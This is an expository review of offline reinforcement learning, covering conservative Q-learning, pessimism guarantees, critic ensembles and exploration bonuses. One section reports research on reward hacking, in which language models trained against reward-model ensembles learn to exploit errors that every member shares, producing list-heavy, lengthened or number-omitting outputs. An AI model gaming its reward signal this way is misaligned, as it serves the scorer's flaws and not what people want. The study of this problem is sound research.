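On D4RL datasets collected by a single policy, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. It did much better than they did on datasets that mix several policies, and in AntMaze. The earlier methods are BEAR, two versions of a similar method called BRAC, and SAC. In the table, a score of 100 corresponds to an expert.

| Dataset | Imitation | Best earlier method | CQL |
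|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Medium AntMaze, diverse routes | 0.0 | 8.0 | 53.7 |
| Large AntMaze, diverse routes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Simulated hand turning a pen, "cloned" data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

On Atari, CQL's advantage over QR-DQN and REM was largest when data were scarce. With 1% of DQN's replay data, it scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, while the better of the other two scored 384. With 10%, it outscored both in three of five games.

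Kumar and colleagues also compared the value each critic predicted for its policy, averaged over recorded states, with the return the policy earned. A negative number in the table means the critic underestimated the return.

| Hopper dataset | CQL | Penalty without the raising term | BEAR | Lower of two critics, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +66 | +3.7 million |
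| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +15 million |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +4 | +26 trillion |

CQL was the only standard method whose average estimates stayed below the actual returns, and the raising term made its estimates much less pessimistic, as the theory predicts. These averages cover recorded states for one simulated robot, so they don't rule out overestimates for particular actions or in states outside the data.

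Kumar and colleagues also tested unfamiliar actions directly. For each state in Hopper's expert data, they compared the recorded action's value with the highest value among randomly chosen actions. With BEAR, the highest random-action value exceeded the recorded action's value, the difference grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher value.

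### Pessimism as a general principle

CQL is an example of pessimism, which means deliberately lowering value estimates where data are scarce. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) works out what this can guarantee. Its first case is a single decision, where each action's estimate is the average of its recorded rewards. Choosing the highest average favors actions with few samples, because their averages vary most. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors in the estimates.

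Suppose one action is worth 1 and has 100 samples, while nine others are worth 0 and have one sample each. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that one of the nine has the highest average is almost 80%. Subtracting 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of samples, lowers the good action's average by 0.3 and the others' by 3. This reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 0.1%.

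For tasks with several steps, their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step. It estimates the value of each action from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimated reward plus next-state value, for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. Whenever this holds, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most

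2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

The proof compares the learned policy with the best policy. The learned policy's true value is at least its penalized estimate, because the penalty covers any overestimate. The best policy's penalized estimate is below its true value by at most twice the sum of its penalties. Since the learned policy has the highest penalized estimate, its true value is below the best policy's by at most the same amount.

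The result is useful because the guarantee depends only on Γ along the best policy's path. If the best policy takes ten steps with Γ = 0.05 at each, the loss is at most 1, however poorly the data cover other actions. If the data miss an important step on that path, Γ is large there and the guarantee may be useless. Jin and colleagues prove that this part of the loss is unavoidable. For tasks where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

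When an agent can explore, it often adds a bonus where data are scarce instead of a penalty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even though their true value might be high.

The size of the penalty also matters. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty of roughly H/√n, where H is the task length and n is the sample count, with one that replaces H with the standard deviation of the outcomes. In a 100-step task, for an action with 100 samples and a standard deviation of 2, the first penalty would be about 10 and the second about 0.2, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

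CQL follows this principle only loosely. Its penalty depends on the ratio π/β, which is the same for ten samples as for ten million if the proportions are equal. With a fixed α, the underestimation therefore remains no matter how much data there is. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of samples, so that the penalty disappears as data accumulate, but their main experiments don't use it. For deep networks, it is hard to find a Γ that reliably covers the error, and CQL avoids estimating one.

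### Values that keep falling and good actions that stay unused

Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, object that CQL's pessimism has no limit. When values are stored in a table, the softmax version keeps lowering the value of an unseen action, though more and more slowly. In a toy problem with a neural network, they found that CQL's values and gradients were several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods after the same amount of training. Such gradients can destabilize the actor, and an agent that later collects new data has to unlearn the pessimism. Cal-QL, a variant for agents that continue training online, stops penalizing values once they fall below a floor.

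Their other objection is that CQL gives recorded actions higher values even when those actions are bad. In the same toy problem, following the critic's gradient from a sampled action often led to a recorded failure instead of a recorded success. Cal-QL has the same bias despite its floor.

RankQ replaces the penalty with a ranking. In successful episodes, the recorded action should have the highest value, followed by a slightly altered copy, a more heavily altered copy, and a random action. In failed episodes, the recorded action only has to rank above a random one. Choi and Xu tested this on a robot stacking cubes in simulation, where about 80% of the offline episodes were failures. After further online training, RankQ's success rate was 64 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. A version of CQL that used only successful episodes barely improved on the starting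 policy, so ignoring failures does not explain the gain. The ranking assumes that actions close to a successful one are usually better than distant ones, which may be false if small changes have large effects.

CQL can also suppress good actions that are rare in the data. For a policy that always takes an action with data frequency f, the penalty D is 1/f − 1, which is 1 when f is 1/2, 9 when f is 1/10, and 99 when f is 1/100. A large enough penalty will outweigh the action's advantage. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found this pattern in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where CQL's scores fell as the share of random actions mixed into expert data rose.

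### Penalizing only some unfamiliar actions

One response is to apply the penalty more selectively. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), or EPQ, penalizes values only in states where the data cover the policy's actions poorly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, go further and try to separate harmful unfamiliar actions from promising ones. Their method, DOSER, treats each action that the policy proposes as follows:

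1. It adds noise to the action and has a diffusion model trained on recorded actions remove it. If the result is far from the original, the action counts as unfamiliar.
2. For an unfamiliar action, a learned model of the environment predicts the next state, and another diffusion model checks whether that state resembles the data.
3. If the next state is unfamiliar, or worth less than the one that the best familiar action leads to, training moves the action's value toward the lowest value possible in the task.
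4. Otherwise, training moves its value toward that of the best familiar action plus a bonus for the better next state.

Because the penalty has a fixed target, values can't fall without limit. On nine MuJoCo datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 93.0 for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that penalizes every unfamiliar action equally. It averaged 91.6, so penalizing selectively added only about 1.6 points. Most of the improvement over CQL must come from better detection of unfamiliar actions and from other differences between the algorithms, such as training targets that use actions like those in the data.

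Selective penalties depend on predictions about untried actions. If the environment model wrongly predicts that a violent motor command leaves the robot upright in a familiar, valuable state, DOSER will raise the command's value instead of lowering it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's accuracy.

### Targets that follow the recorded episode

Another approach makes the targets less dependent on the policy's own choices, so that a weaker penalty is enough. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine CQL's penalty with targets that look several steps ahead along a recorded episode. Their method, CPQL, uses the target

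r + γ[(1 − λ)Q(s′, π(s′)) + λG′]

where π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state, G′ is the target for the action actually recorded there, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-step training corresponds to λ = 0. In the table example, where the policy prefers the missing action valued at 5, the target for s₁ is 4.5 at λ = 0, 2.7 at λ = 0.5 and 1.26 at λ = 0.9, before any penalty. The correct value for the recorded behavior is 0.9.

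In theory, these targets lead to the value of a mixed policy that follows the recorded behavior with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Kim and Oh prove that the best such mixture does at least as well as the recorded behavior if α is large enough to outweigh sampling errors. However, this guarantee does not directly cover the algorithm's actor, because the actor represents only the learned part of the mixture.

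They also bound how far the learned policy is from the best possible one. The bound contains the ratio of the learned policy's action probabilities to those in the data, which can grow without limit when the policy chooses actions that are rare in the data. A higher λ gives this ratio less weight but adds a loss that depends on how far the recorded behavior is from optimal. The best λ is therefore higher when the recorded behavior is closer to optimal.

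The table shows average scores from Kim and Oh's comparison on D4RL.

| Method | 15 MuJoCo datasets | 8 simulated-hand datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| EPQ | 79.6 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

In all three groups, the original CQL now scores lower than IQL, which has no penalty. The penalty is still useful, since CPQL keeps CQL's softmax term and mainly changes the targets.

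### Choosing the penalty without a simulator

Kim and Oh describe CQL as highly sensitive to α. In their Walker2d tests, CQL's scores changed sharply with α, while CPQL's changed less. According to *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, as α increases, the average value of recorded actions rises above that of the policy's actions, so the policy moves toward the data. If α is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the method becomes close to imitation.

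Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically on D4RL. Training raises α when the difference between the softmax term and the recorded values exceeds a threshold, and lowers it otherwise. This worked much better than a fixed α in AntMaze, but someone still has to choose the threshold. They set it to 10 for the MuJoCo robots and 5 for the simulated hand and a kitchen task. They also describe how to decide reliably when to stop training as an open problem.

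The newer methods are also hard to tune. DOSER needs a stronger penalty for narrow datasets than for varied ones, and it adds settings for the detection threshold and the bonus. CPQL adds λ, whose best value depends on how good the recorded behavior is. Without a simulator, it may not be possible to identify the right settings from the data alone.

No choice of α removes every source of error in the network. The DR3 experiments showed that CQL's features still become too similar during long training. CQL's values also diverged on the reduced D4RL datasets until Yue and colleagues added LayerNorm.

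### States outside the dataset

The penalty in Jin and colleagues' theory covers every state and action, but CQL applies its penalty only at recorded states, so its values in unfamiliar states depend on how the network generalizes. The network may also assign higher values there to actions like the recorded ones, but no term in the loss requires this.

DOSER addresses part of this problem by penalizing unfamiliar actions that it predicts will lead to unfamiliar states. But the penalty, like BCQ and similar methods, does not guide the agent once it reaches a state outside the dataset.

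## Disagreement between value networks as a sign of error

CQL lowers the value of any action that is more frequent under the policy than in the data, whether or not the critic's estimate is wrong. A more selective penalty would fall mainly on estimates that the data do not determine. One way to find these estimates is to train a deep ensemble, which is a group of critics trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and compare the critics' outputs. The comparison works for any input, including states outside the dataset.

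Training moves every critic toward the targets for the recorded state-action pairs, so the critics end up with similar values for those pairs. Training does not fix their values for other pairs, so those values depend partly on the starting weights. If a dataset contains motor commands only up to 60% of full force, two critics might both value a 50% command at 40, while one values a full-force command at 90 and the other values it at 20. The gap of 70 suggests that the data do not determine the value of the full-force command. In the tandem experiments on Atari, the two networks likewise differed most on the actions that the active agent rarely took.

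Researchers use disagreement between critics to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited data. This is different from randomness in the outcomes. If an action yields a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, its value is 5, and with enough data all the critics' estimates should be 5.

The method assumes that the critics make different errors away from the data. This is a strong assumption, because the critics usually have the same data, architecture and training method. If both critics estimated the value of the full-force command at 90 and its true value were 0, the gap between their estimates would be zero despite an error of 90.

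### The lowest of many critics

Clipped double Q-learning, which uses the lower of two estimates in the target, already penalizes disagreement slightly. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested using more critics in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Their method, SAC-N, is the actor-critic algorithm SAC with N critics. It uses the lowest of the N estimates in every target and trains the actor to maximize the lowest estimate. SAC-N needs no model of the recorded behavior and no separate penalty on unfamiliar actions.

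If the N estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest one averages about

m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula gives a multiple of 0.60 for two critics and 1.56 for ten, close to the exact values of 0.56 and 1.54. According to *UNIQ* (2026), the multiple grows roughly as √(2 log N), so it rises slowly. Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles it.

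Suppose the critics' estimates average 100 with a standard deviation of 1 for a recorded action, and 110 with a standard deviation of 10 for an unseen action.

| Critics | Multiple of σ | Lowest estimate, recorded action | Lowest estimate, unseen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 99.4 | 104.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 97.0 | 79.6 |

With two critics the agent still prefers the unseen action, and with ten it prefers the recorded one.

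An and colleagues trained ten critics on HalfCheetah. Throughout training, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about actions from the behavior policy, and taking the minimum of their estimates lowered the values of random actions more. This difference grew with the number of critics.

Across 18 MuJoCo datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, 49.9 for imitation and 16.2 for ordinary SAC with two critics. On Hopper's medium data, adding critics raised SAC's score from 0.8 to 100.3. But the number of critics needed varied widely between tasks. The table shows how many critics An and colleagues chose for SAC-N and for its refinement, EDAC.

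| Tasks | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20, or 100 for expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |
| Simulated hand | 100 | 20 or 50 |

Datasets from the replay buffers of agents in training needed only five critics or fewer, probably because these datasets contain a wide range of actions.

### Critics that slope the same way

An and colleagues traced SAC-N's need for hundreds of critics to the critics' gradients, meaning how each critic's value estimate changes with the action. SAC-N performed much worse when these gradients pointed in similar directions.

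Suppose a motor command has two parts, one for the hip and one for the knee, and all critics value a recorded command at 100. A stronger hip command raises the estimate by 10 in some critics and lowers it by 10 in others, so the lowest estimate falls to 90. A stronger knee command raises the estimate by 10 in every critic, so the lowest estimate rises to 110. An actor that maximizes the lowest estimate will therefore strengthen the knee command, and adding critics with the same slope for the knee would not prevent this.

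Close to a recorded action, the variance of the estimates at distance k in direction w is about k²wᵀVw, where V is the covariance matrix of the critics' gradients. An and colleagues prove that if each gradient has length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, the variance in some direction is at most k²ε(N − 1)/(dN), where N is the number of critics and d is the number of action dimensions. If the gradients nearly coincide, ε is close to zero, so some nearby unseen actions receive almost no penalty.

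EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds the cosine similarity between the critics' gradients at recorded actions to the loss. This makes the gradients point in different directions while the critics still fit the same values at those actions. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the MuJoCo datasets, about the same as SAC-N, with far fewer critics. On Hopper, it used 1.8 GB of memory, compared with 5.1 GB for SAC-N with 500 critics, and ran faster than CQL. On the pen-turning task, with only 25 human demonstrations, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

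A more direct approach rewarded the critics for disagreeing at recorded actions, but it failed on Walker2d's expert data. With a weak reward, the values grew until they overflowed, and with a stronger one they became far too low. With EDAC, the standard deviation across critics was 1.2 for recorded actions and 10.5 for random ones. EDAC depends on this contrast because an equally large penalty everywhere would not favor the recorded actions.

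However, EDAC's added term creates part of the disagreement between its value networks, so the disagreement does not only reflect uncertainty left by the data. An and colleagues gave this term weights from 0 to 1,000, depending on the dataset.

### Shared and independent targets

In SAC-N and EDAC, all critics train toward the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this discards information about later uncertainty. Their example is an agent that moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward when it lands at 0.75 or beyond. The policy always moves the agent right by 0.1. The dataset covers the line except between −0.33 and 0.33.

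The data covers the area around −0.8 well, but an agent there has to cross the gap to reach the reward, so its value should be uncertain. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained 64 critics with independent targets, each computed from that critic's own estimate for the next state. The critics extrapolated differently in the gap, and bootstrapping carried the differences back to the states on the left, so their estimates varied much more there than to the right of the gap. With shared targets, all critics learn the same value at −0.8, so they agree there despite the gap ahead. Pessimism about the gap can then affect the estimate at −0.8 only by lowering the shared target.

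Ghasemipour and colleagues show that it can turn into optimism on the way. They analyze infinitely wide networks and a pessimistic estimate equal to the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. Let D be the differences between critics, at the next state-action pairs, that come from their starting weights. Let C describe how strongly each recorded pair's target influences the prediction for each next pair, and let B = I + γC + γ²C² + …, which carries effects back through repeated rounds of bootstrapping. The amounts subtracted are

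independent targets: √(mean[(BD)²])

shared targets: B√(mean[D²])

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The amount for independent targets is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative. With shared targets it can be, because C may contain negative numbers. This happens when raising the target for one pair lowers the prediction for another.

For example, suppose the standard deviations in D are 1 and 3 for two pairs, and the relevant row of B is (1, −0.5). With shared targets, the amount subtracted is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the supposedly pessimistic estimate is 0.5 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets and unrelated differences, the amount subtracted is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8.

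Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this can occur in actual datasets by generating 1,000 random ones and calculating the effect for linear models, where the same formulas hold. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, with 30-dimensional states and actions and γ = 0.5. After they excluded cases where training could diverge, 221 of the remaining datasets gave an optimistic bonus to at least one state-action pair. The data were artificial, so the result shows that the problem is easy to produce but not how often it affects real tasks.

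The MSG algorithm gives each critic its own targets and trains the actor to maximize the critics' mean estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. For some tasks, it also adds a small penalty like CQL's. MSG did much better than earlier methods in the larger AntMaze mazes.

| AntMaze, diverse routes | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
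| Medium | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets and either 4 or 64 critics failed to solve the medium and large mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

The evidence from MuJoCo is less clear. Taking the minimum with shared targets worked as well as MSG with four critics, but did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64 critics. This is hard to reconcile with SAC-N, which succeeded with shared targets and up to 500 critics. Differences in training and tuning may explain the conflict. Independent targets probably matter most in tasks like AntMaze, where uncertainty must propagate back through many steps, but An and colleagues did not test SAC-N on AntMaze.

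MSG's MuJoCo scores barely changed between 4 and 64 critics, perhaps partly because MSG sets the strength of its penalty directly, while SAC-N can strengthen its penalty only by adding critics. By the formula for the expected minimum, SAC-N would need about 19,000 critics for a penalty of four standard deviations. This comparison is rough because SAC-N also applies its penalty in every target, where it accumulates.

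### Errors that every member makes

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for language models that score other models' responses, but the argument applies to any group of predictors. Write the error of member j as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all N members and the individual parts uⱼ are independent with equal variance. Then

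variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/N

expected disagreement = ((N − 1)/N) · Var(u)

where disagreement is the mean squared distance from the ensemble's average. The common error c does not appear in the disagreement, and adding members does not reduce it. If every true value were higher by some amount and every member's error lower by the same amount, the members' outputs would be identical. No calculation on the outputs alone can therefore reveal the common error. That takes outside evidence, such as the returns an agent actually receives.

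Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for how many independent members a group is worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, ten members are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2.

Critics are likely to make the same errors, since ReLU networks trained on the same data may all extend the same trend beyond it. *CARE-VI* (2026) notes that disagreement between a pair of critics cannot represent an error that both make. Training the actor makes the problem worse, because an action that only some critics overrate gets a low pessimistic estimate, so the actor tends to find actions that all of them overrate.

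Clear examples come from reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. Reward models do not bootstrap, but training against them also favors responses whose scores are too high. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, using a different seed each time. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes.

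All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often gave their highest scores to different responses. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses in a summarization task, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models chose better summaries than a single reward model, and that they helped more when their members differed more. Each ensemble or single model chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model then compared that summary with one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining.

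Yet training against the more varied ensembles still produced some of the same failures as training against single models:

- In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
- In a summarization task, summaries became twice as long, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones.
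- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so accounting for disagreement could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. The reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for today's models. But the limitation applies at any model size, because disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes.

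### Checking disagreement against real returns

To find out how well disagreement tracks error, researchers have to compare the critics' predictions with returns from actual episodes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, using a puzzle task from OGBench, a benchmark suite for offline learning. They took 128 held-out state-action pairs and moved each action toward a random one, in six levels from unchanged to fully random. For each resulting action, they ran 64 episodes that began with it and then followed the trained policy, and compared the average return with the prediction of two critics.

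The critics' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the size of the prediction error. However, Li and colleagues first averaged the results at each level over all pairs and eight training runs, so the correlation rests on only six points. Ranking the levels by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error, except that two neighboring levels were swapped. This shows that average disagreement can indicate where average error is large, but not that disagreement identifies which individual estimates are wrong. The test also changed only the actions, not the states.

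Another signal tracked the error nearly as well as disagreement did, and it doesn't require comparing critics. These critics predict a distribution of possible returns instead of one number, so Li and colleagues could measure the share of that distribution above the 95th percentile of returns in the dataset. This share had a rank correlation of 0.886 with the error.

They also used disagreement to set how pessimistic the training is. Their method can give less weight to high predicted returns, by a fixed amount or by an amount that grows with disagreement. In the table, overestimation is a fraction of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in the dataset.

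| Pessimism | Overestimation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 49.0% |
| Fixed, weak | 0.300 | 50.5% |
| Fixed, medium | 0.220 | 45.5% |
| Fixed, strong | 0.105 | 36.5% |
| Scaled by disagreement | 0.165 | 51.5% |

Scaling pessimism by disagreement removed more than half of the overestimation without lowering the success rate, whereas strong fixed pessimism lowered it substantially. The success rate was slightly higher with scaled pessimism than with none, but the difference was well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

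*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the gap between two critics early in training with the differences between ten separately trained agents. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the early gap explained 77% of the variation in those differences. The gap can therefore indicate how much the result depends on chance in training. The differences between agents don't measure error, however, because ten agents that all made the same error would still be consistent with each other.

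Such limits matter in medicine, where testing a wrong estimate could harm a patient. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses an ensemble to rank possible treatments for sepsis and reports the ensemble's disagreement alongside each value. The paper treats this disagreement as an aid to ranking, not as a calibrated uncertainty or a probability that a treatment is safe.

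### Cheaper ways to get disagreement

Training 64 separate critics is practical for small robot simulations but not for large networks, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three designs that require less compute. A multi-head network shares all layers except the last, which outputs one estimate per member. A MIMO network takes several copies of the input, produces several outputs, and shares everything in between. A batch ensemble has common weights that each member rescales slightly.

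| Design, with 64 members | Training speed relative to one critic |
|---|---|
| Separate networks | 11% |
| Batch ensemble | 29% |
| MIMO | 61% |
| Multi-head | 88% |

The designs that need less compute were competitive on MuJoCo, where batch ensembles did best, but failed in AntMaze with most settings. Sharing layers probably makes the members generalize similarly, which would remove the differences the method relies on. Reward models show a similar pattern. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights added throughout a network) were harder to exploit than ensembles with only separate final layers.

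The cheapest option is to use the two critics that most actor-critic methods already have. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take half the gap between them as the standard deviation and subtract it from their mean. With the setting they used in all their tests, this is simply the lower of the two estimates:

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2 = min(Q₁, Q₂)

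The method also adds a step before computing a target, shifting the policy's action a short distance in the direction that raises this lower estimate. The shift favors nearby actions to which the critics assign similar, high values. It improved both TD3+BC and diffusion Q-learning on D4RL, but it would still favor an action whose value both critics overestimate.

Good results may not require a large ensemble. *UNIQ* notes that ReBRAC, with two carefully tuned critics and LayerNorm, can match or exceed EDAC. But ReBRAC also imitates the recorded actions, so its success does not show that two critics measure uncertainty as well as fifty.

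## Deliberately high value for new states: exploration bonuses

Offline methods avoid, lower or give less weight to high value estimates where data are scarce. An agent that collects its own data often benefits from high values there, because if it always chooses proven actions, it may never discover a better one. Designers therefore sometimes give unvisited states and untried actions high values on purpose, a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

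*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with one state and two actions, worth 0.1 and 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If both estimates start at 0, it picks its first action at random. If it picks the worse action, that action's estimate rises above 0 and the agent repeats it forever. If both estimates start at 2, the estimate for the first action falls once the agent tries it, so the agent tries the other action too and ends up with the better one.

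### R-MAX and optimistic initial values

Researchers long treated high initial values as a useful trick with no theory behind it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) justified the trick with a proof in *R-max*. Their algorithm keeps a table that records, for each action in each state, the reward and where the action leads. Every entry starts with the largest possible reward and a transition to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. The agent computes the best plan according to this table and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks the entry as known and replaces the imaginary transition with the observed transition frequencies.

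The proof relies on the table never undervaluing unknown entries. If the best plan according to the table stays among known entries, it must be close to optimal, because the table's values are accurate there and too high everywhere else. If the plan leaves the known entries, the agent learns something new. The number of entries to learn is finite, so R-MAX reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the task.

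However, the guarantee requires an enormous amount of experience. For ten states, a ten-step planning horizon, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm's formula gives 64 billion trials of each action in each state before it counts as known. Rao and Whiteson add that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its exploration within each state is random until the agent has learned that state's entries.

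### Bonuses that shrink with visits

R-MAX treats an action as either known or unknown. A count bonus instead declines gradually. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, compute Q-values from

Q(s, a) = average reward + γ · (average of max Q(s′, a′)) + β/√N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit and 0.1 after 100. Untried actions start at 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible when no reward exceeds 1. The square root reflects how quickly the error of an average shrinks with more samples. Pessimistic methods subtract a term of the same form.

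Because the bonus is part of the equation for Q, bootstrapping carries it back to familiar states. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 0.5 where it stands, or walk ten steps to a room it has visited once, where the bonus is 1. At γ = 0.99, that bonus is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, from where the agent stands, so it walks to the room. After four visits the bonus has fallen to 0.5, which is worth only 0.45 from ten steps away, so the agent takes the reward instead. An agent choosing randomly among four directions would follow the same ten-step path about once in a million attempts.

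Counting works only if states recur, and a video game seldom shows exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a "pseudo-count" from a model that predicts how probable each screen is. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterward, the pseudo-count is

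ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If observing a state once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model had little left to learn about that state.

Bellemare and colleagues tested their exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, a DQN-type agent with β = 0.05 learned to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. They also tried optimistic initial values on five hard games, but these helped in only one.

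### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty without counting. Their method, RND, works as follows:

1. It creates a target network with random weights that never change. For any screen, this network outputs a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
2. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens that the agent sees and learns to reproduce the target network's output.
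3. The squared difference between the two outputs is the bonus. It is usually small for screens like those the predictor has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones.
4. RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of its typical size, and the agent learns from both the game's rewards and the bonus.

Burda and colleagues checked that the error tracks novelty by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new images of that digit.

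The table gives average scores after about two billion frames of training. All three agents use PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies.

| Game | PPO without a bonus | Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
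| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In 2018, random network distillation (RND) became the first method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. But RND agents rarely finished the level, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors for an immediate reward. The bonus worked well for exploring nearby new states, but it was too small to make up for losing that reward when the benefit came much later.

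### Why networks lose their optimism

Raising the bias of a neural network's final layer can make all its Q-values start high, but Rashid and colleagues show why this optimism rarely lasts. They trained ten networks, all with initial outputs near 3, on a few data points. Elsewhere, the outputs did not stay near 3 and differed dramatically between networks. This happens because different inputs share weights, which also drives self-excitation.

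Adding a bonus to the reward does not fully solve this problem. The agent receives the bonus only for actions it has taken, so the values of untried actions still depend on how the network generalizes. With ordinary initialization, the network's outputs start near zero, which is the lowest possible value if no reward is negative.

Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the network. Their method, OPIQ, uses

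Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

both to choose actions and to compute targets. With C = 1 and M = 2, the added term is 1 for an untried action, 0.25 after one visit and 0.01 after nine. Training cannot erase it, because it depends only on the count.

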